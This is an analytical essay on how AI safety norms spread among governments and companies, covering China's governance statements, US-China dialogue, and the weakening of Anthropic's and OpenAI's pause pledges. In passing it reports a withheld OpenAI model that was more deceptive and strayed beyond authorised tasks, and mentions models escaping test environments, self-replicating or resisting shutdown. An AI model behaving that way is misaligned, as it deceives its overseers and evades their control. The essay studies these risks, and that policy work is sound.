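On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance signed Qing Yuan. 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

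The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, but Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) reprinted the passage in full on the journal's website eleven days later. The warning is therefore unlikely to have been published by oversight, though the reprint doesn't show that the party leadership has adopted the view as policy.

Much of the essay is about who makes the rules. It criticises unnamed countries for imposing export controls, bypassing the United Nations and forming small clubs that ignore developing countries. It argues that governments should respect each state's right to choose its own form of regulation, and should begin cooperating on less sensitive matters such as disaster relief and public health. It also calls for safety red lines but does not propose slowing AI down. The Asian governments at Bangkok in 1993 had similarly accepted a norm while disputing how powerful states used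 it.

China has also built its own forum. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aims include safe and fair AI. Some governments may accept safety rules more readily from Shanghai than from London, much as Argentina and Brazil trusted their joint nuclear agency before they joined the NPT. The organization has no record of carrying out inspections so far.

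Chinese officials have not all said the same thing. Two months before the essay, the Foreign Ministry answered Amodei's call to slow down by warning against "fearmongering". The ministry seems to regard talk of catastrophe as an American tactic. The two positions are compatible if officials think the danger is real but doubt the motives of the people describing it. The ministry may also have been answering a foreign rival while the journal was instructing party members. If so, the journal is the better guide to what officials are supposed to believe, because its writers have less to gain from impressing foreigners.

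A binding law would be stronger evidence than either. China's State Council included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The content of any law will matter more than its date. A law that required developers to test for loss of control, and let officials stop a release, would go further than California's law.

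### Talking to Washington

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They discussed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Sedensky (2026) describes in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and hold another round of dialogue by the end of November.

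Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the AI safety channel between the two countries or what each side would tell the other. So an American official who learned that a Chinese model had escaped its test environment would not know whether to expect a call. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

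The two governments described the agreement in different words. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), the bulletin on the agreement from China's state news agency, Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. Its only sentence on AI reports Xi's call for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

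If Bessent's account is right, the promise extends one that Xi made to President Biden about nuclear decisions. It would reduce one serious danger, but it has little to do with testing new models or deciding when to withhold them. Neither side announced a way to check compliance, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a commander had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

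EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen, Xi asked for coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China could look like the more responsible power with little risk of having to carry out global rules, since Washington had already rejected them.

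### India, the Gulf and South Korea

India stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and attacked its terms, but it joined the AI summits and then changed their agenda as host. It called the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and organised it around people, planet and progress. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. For a country with few frontier developers of its own, cheap access to AI may reasonably seem more urgent than tests for dangerous capabilities. But making safety only one of several themes also puts less pressure on safety on the companies that attend.

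Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depend on American chips, and this dependence has shaped the safety practices they have adopted. In May 2025 the UAE agreed with Washington to build a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi and promised to align its national security rules with American ones. Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, that same month. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 to buy advanced Nvidia chips on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

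Miller's research on nuclear sanctions would lead one to expect this. American conditions mainly concern theft and diversion of chips, so they give the Gulf states little reason to test whether a model could help build a biological weapon. G42's framework goes further on paper and has all nine of METR's elements, but the company has more reason than most to reassure American officials.

Of the five, South Korea has gone furthest in law. It co-hosted the 2024 summit, opened a safety institute that November and passed its AI Basic Act in December. The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government has postponed fines for at least a year. Kraus cites commentators who consider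 the act much friendlier to innovation than the EU's.

A fine of that size would not be enough to make a large developer delay a launch. A company might still comply to stay on good terms with officials, or because it looks to the act for what a responsible developer does. The law could also become stricter once officials have experience with it.

### The founding states change the subject

While these states were joining, the countries that had started the process were moving away from it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, and Vice President JD Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. Months later, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a new duty to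 resist burdensome foreign regulation. At their 2025 summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a statement on AI that did not contain the word "safety".

Kraus attributes much, but not all, of the change to the Trump administration. France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before Trump's election. It wanted to protect Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O had been a French minister. Competition with China, lobbying and AI's commercial success pushed other governments in the same direction.

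The founding states gave up more of the safety language than of the safety work. Britain published its findings on more than 30 systems ten months after it renamed its institute. The network of institutes also replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science, but its members continued to test models together. This is the reverse of decoupling, because the practice outlasted the public commitment. A newcomer that relied on what the founding states said in 2025, without access to their testers, would have overestimated the change and concluded that safety had fallen out of favour.

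Britain returned to the older language on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, whose members include China, India, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

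Xi and Burnham had now asked for human control in nearly the same words. They should easily agree on that phrase, but their agreement would show little, because no government wants to lose control. The clause on independent checks will be harder to negotiate. China may not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories, and Trump rejected global rules eleven days before Burnham's proposal. If the negotiators drop independent checks to get everyone's signature, the compact will resemble the face-saving agreements that *Deflective Cooperation* describes.

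### China and South Korea on the four questions

| Question | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| When did it adopt the norms? | concern from 2021 or earlier; institute launched at a summit; stronger warnings as evidence grew | institute and law in the months after it co-hosted a summit |
| Did it copy or rework them? | reworked them around innovation, sovereignty and opposition to export controls | borrowed the institute and a familiar computing threshold |
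| Does it do costly or unseen work? | some institutions test models; no known duty on developers to test for loss of control | a binding duty to manage risk, with tiny and postponed fines |
| What did it do as founding states loosened? | strengthened its language in 2025 and 2026 | brought its law into force on time, but delayed fines |

Emulation does not explain China's record well. A government copying the founding states would have played down catastrophic risk in 2025, but TC260 made preventing loss of control a general principle seven months after the Paris summit. Persuasion explains this well, at least among the specialists who draft such texts. Status-seeking also explains it, because China could gain standing with developing countries and with scientists worried about AI risk just as the US government lost interest in the issue.

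South Korea looks more like a state that joined a group and learned its role. It set up its AI safety institute when its allies did and wrote a law that resembled theirs. It also kept to its timetable after the United States changed course, which suggests it was not simply imitating others, although repealing the law would have taken more effort than letting it take effect. The light penalties suggest that the government wanted the norm to cost domestic companies very little.

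China and South Korea do worst on the third question, because neither government is known to have stopped a company from releasing a frontier model over a safety test result. China has less excuse than South Korea, since its officials already review chatbots for political content before public release. They could use the same process to require test results on self-replication or resistance to shutdown, without a new law or an agreement with Washington.

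## What happens when incumbents loosen their own rules

Theories of socialization mostly assume that the group a newcomer joins still holds its norm. But between early 2025 and the spring of 2026, the three incumbents and Meta all weakened the central promise of their frameworks, to stop if a model became too dangerous. Then in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model over safety. A newcomer could therefore infer a much weaker norm from these companies' written commitments than from their actions.

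### The pause pledges before and after

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's report on the company dropping that pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was more precise. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger protection against theft, Anthropic would pause training until that protection was ready. It would withdraw a released model or delete its weights if milder measures failed.

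Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update so far. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern models able to compress two years of AI progress into one:

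- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument.** Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a single rival has such a model and cannot show that it is safe, neither promise applies.

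Anthropic had always left itself some exception to its own rules. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. By 2025 a footnote let it lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In 2026 the exception became part of the policy's basic structure.

OpenAI had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it may reduce its own safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*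 concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

| Company | Earlier pledge | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | pause training until the required security is in place (2025) | delay only if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals can show strong safety (2026) |
| OpenAI | release nothing above "medium" risk after safeguards, and develop nothing further above "high" (2023) | halt at Critical, but possibly lower safeguards if a rival has weaker ones (2025) |
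| Google DeepMind | put development or release on hold, or take extra precautions, if safeguards are not ready (2024) | release once the responsible body judges the remaining risk acceptable (2026) |
| Meta | stop development at the critical level (2025) | executives may ask for more tests or safeguards, or approve release (2026) |

The later entries for Google DeepMind and Meta are based on the Future of Life Institute, whose reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments. But in December 2025, eight months after OpenAI added its clause, METR still counted conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks. The number of such conditions can therefore stay the same even if the conditions become weaker.

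### A reason that is hard to copy safely

Anthropic attributed its change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presented the new version as more transparent. The company now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and must seek outside review if the report involves a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information.

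The index's reviewers were unconvinced. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another objected that all the developers now excuse themselves from strictly applying their frameworks when competitors don't follow similar practices, which the institute thinks encourages a race to the bottom. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

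Anthropic's reasoning is sound if no other company would imitate its pause. But in 2025 it called its approach "exportable" and hoped other companies would use it as a prototype. If every developer copied the 2026 version, each would be waiting for the others. In the earlier example of ten developers, A acts whatever the others do, while J waits for all nine. Anthropic has moved from A's position towards J's, and a cascade can't start without at least one developer in A's position.

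### Restraint in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI stayed near the frontier by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

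On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety projects. Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another. Amodei promised to extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

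The delay is better evidence of conviction than a revised policy is, because Anthropic loses time in a close race. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering eleven days earlier. New shareholders therefore saw it slow down almost at once. But smaller research projects continued, and outsiders can't check what standard Anthropic will apply in January.

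No published rule clearly required the delay. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and neither of the two conditions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* obviously applied. In April 2026 Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and the July version kept that sentence. Anthropic delayed on its own judgement and could reverse the decision without breaking a promise.

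In the same essay, Amodei called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", but asked governments to block the training or release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. This would legally bind every developer to a duty much like the one Anthropic had stopped accepting unilaterally. His proposal is consistent with the company's reasoning in February, though it also suits Anthropic's commercial interests.

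Anthropic's delay lasted only six weeks, but it went further than what the incumbents had offered in the summer because Anthropic acted before the others. The institute found that the incumbents' calls for a possible pause all depended on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on verifiable terms, and that no company had committed to go first.

### Which signal a newcomer is likely to follow

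The effect on a newcomer depends partly on why it adopted the norm. If it was imitating incumbents, it will be copying from current policies, which contain exceptions that depend on what competitors do. Its engineers may take more notice when an incumbent postpones a training run, because they know how much a delay sets a company back. A company worried about penalties will pay most attention to the documents that incumbents write for regulators. OpenAI (2026) published one in May on how its practices match Californian and European rules, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for work that goes beyond the law. The pledges that incumbents have weakened also mostly go beyond the law, so a newcomer could loosen its own in the same way and still have to meet the legal minimum.

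The risk levels in DeepSeek's policy depend on rivals' releases, as OpenAI's exception does. OpenAI treats the comparison as a reason to depart from its normal rules, whereas DeepSeek uses it to decide which rules apply. The similarity may hint at influence, but nothing shows that DeepSeek took the idea from OpenAI, and the European code also makes some allowance for models similar to ones already known to be safe.

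Some evidence suggests that news of restraint spreads too. In reporting DeepSeek's policy, Liu mentioned the incumbents' pauses but not their weaker pledges. Liu also doubted that companies would keep voluntary promises once safety conflicted with profit. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asked whether anyone else would slow down, but as of 5 December it was too early to tell.

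In the short run, the policy texts will probably influence what newcomers write more than the delays will, but the delays will probably have more effect on what newcomers' staff think is possible. If the delays end in January and the exceptions stay in the policies, the texts will likely matter more.

### The exception for India

In the nuclear precedent, the leading states never fulfilled one of their promises and made an exception to their rules for a friendly country. After India's 1974 nuclear test, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their exports. In 1992 its members agreed to sell nuclear technology only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, though the five recognised nuclear powers were exempt from this condition. Countries that had given up the bomb could see access to this trade as part of their reward.

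In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 it persuaded the group to exempt India from the rule. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors and continue its moratorium on testing. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to agree to the exemption.

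Pakistan wanted the same exemption as India, and the United States refused. In 2010 China confirmed that it would supply two more reactors to Pakistan, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004. Pakistan also cited India's exemption when it blocked talks on ending the production of material for nuclear bombs. But no member left the NPT to seek the terms India had received.

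People still disagree about how much damage the exemption did. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported it because it brought more of India's plants under inspection. Critics replied that it rewarded a country for staying outside the treaty. China had already built reactors in Pakistan and had strategic reasons to build more, so the exemption may have given it an argument for what it already wanted to do.

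The five powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 2000 the treaty's members agreed on thirteen practical steps, but the five powers neglected most of them. Many of the states that had kept their own commitments responded by writing a stricter norm, and 122 countries voted in 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, so it has not removed any warheads, but it shows that followers can hold on to a norm when leaders neglect it. AI companies would find this harder than governments do, because a developer that adopts stricter rules than the incumbents still has to compete with them.

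### The torture ban after 2001

In *Norm Regress* (2009), the political scientist Ryder McKeown argues that Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle can run backwards. People inside a leading state challenge a norm that almost everyone had taken for granted, reopening debate about it. Other states may then feel freer to ignore it. He studies American policy on torture after the September 2001 attacks.

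In August 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure or death. The CIA used waterboarding and other brutal methods on prisoners held in secret. The government narrowed the definition of torture and never claimed a right to use it, which let it keep endorsing the ban while doing much of what the ban was meant to prevent. The memo leaked in 2004 and the department withdrew it. Congress restricted the military's methods in 2005, and President Obama ordered the CIA to follow the same limits in 2009.

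Manfred Nowak, the UN's expert on torture, said in 2006 that many governments now answered his criticism by saying they did nothing the United States didn't do. But plenty of governments had tortured prisoners long before 2001, so their use of this excuse doesn't show that the American example led them to torture.

*Breaking the Ban?* (2019), by Averell Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink, found no effect on human rights trends worldwide, but states that had helped the CIA programme behaved worse, especially those with weak legal protections at home. This contradicts the strongest form of McKeown's fear but supports a narrower one. If AI follows the same pattern, weaker pledges at Anthropic or OpenAI should most affect the conduct of their close partners and of developers in countries with no binding safety law.

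### When a lower standard comes to feel normal

McKeown's challengers knew they were attacking a norm. A newer argument is that organisations can abandon a norm without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

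Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They identify four causes of such drift and illustrate them with *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX:

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. In AI it comes from competition between companies and between the United States and China.
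- **False assurance** comes from past success. If a model passes its tests and nothing terrible happens, people trust both the model and the tests more than they should.
- **Structural secrecy** means that a warning never reaches anyone with the power to act on it, simply because different teams do different work.
- **Weakening oversight** leaves a company checking itself. Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and AI developers write and apply their own frameworks.

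A company can complete every safety process and still drift, without anyone acting in bad faith, because the drift happens inside those processes. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend safety teams that report outside the chain of command responsible for launches, and independent investigators who publish their findings in full.

Their argument is conceptual. They chose three well-documented disasters to show how drift works, and state that these cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. The comparison leaves out organisations that drifted without an accident, or that noticed the drift and recovered.

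The argument does not fit Anthropic's February 2026 change very well, because the company announced it and gave reasons. It fits some smaller revisions better. On 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its third-level security standard to a model, it added more kinds of malicious insider to those the standard did not have to stop. It explained that the main danger came from users getting past safeguards, not from stolen weights. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not cross its threshold for automated research if overall AI progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

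Both changes may be correct, and a list of amendments can make learning from experience look the same as drift. Anthropic also tightened some rules in this period, for example by letting its independent trust demand outside reviews. Drift is the more likely explanation when a developer changes a rule just before the rule would constrain it. OpenAI's August 2026 rewrite fits this pattern, although the company had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level.

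Newcomers are at risk because they never knew the earlier standard. A developer that arrives in 2027 and carefully copies current practice could be fully socialized into a norm that incumbents would have rejected in 2023.

### Can newcomers change the incumbents?

Newcomers may also influence incumbents, whose policies now provide a route for it. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, a newcomer can change Anthropic's obligations without persuading anyone there. A newcomer that catches up can end Anthropic's duty to delay as the leader, and if it has a highly capable model and no convincing safety case, it also prevents the second duty from applying.

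OpenAI's exception rests on the assumption that relaxing its own safeguards adds little risk when a rival's are already weak. Suppose a newcomer's model blocks 20% of attempts to get help with an attack, OpenAI's blocks 90%, and an attacker tries both. If the two models' refusals are independent, the attacker succeeds 82% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.9). If OpenAI lowers its block rate to 50%, the attacker's success rate rises to 90%, a fairly small change.

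But suppose the newcomer then improves to 90%. With OpenAI still at 50%, the attacker succeeds 55% of the time, compared with 19% if OpenAI had never relaxed. OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival, so it should have to tighten again. That only works if it keeps checking its rivals and tightens as quickly as it loosened.

Newcomers may have influenced incumbents on military work. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, joining the newcomers xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. But governments were offering contracts to all of these companies, so the incumbents might have changed their policies without the newcomers' example. The incumbents also compete mainly with one another, which makes it hard to blame newcomers for the weaker pause pledges.

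Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better and no more expensive to adopt, though it does not promise to delay a model while it catches up. If a newcomer found a cheap and effective way to protect open weights, for example, the incumbents could copy it.
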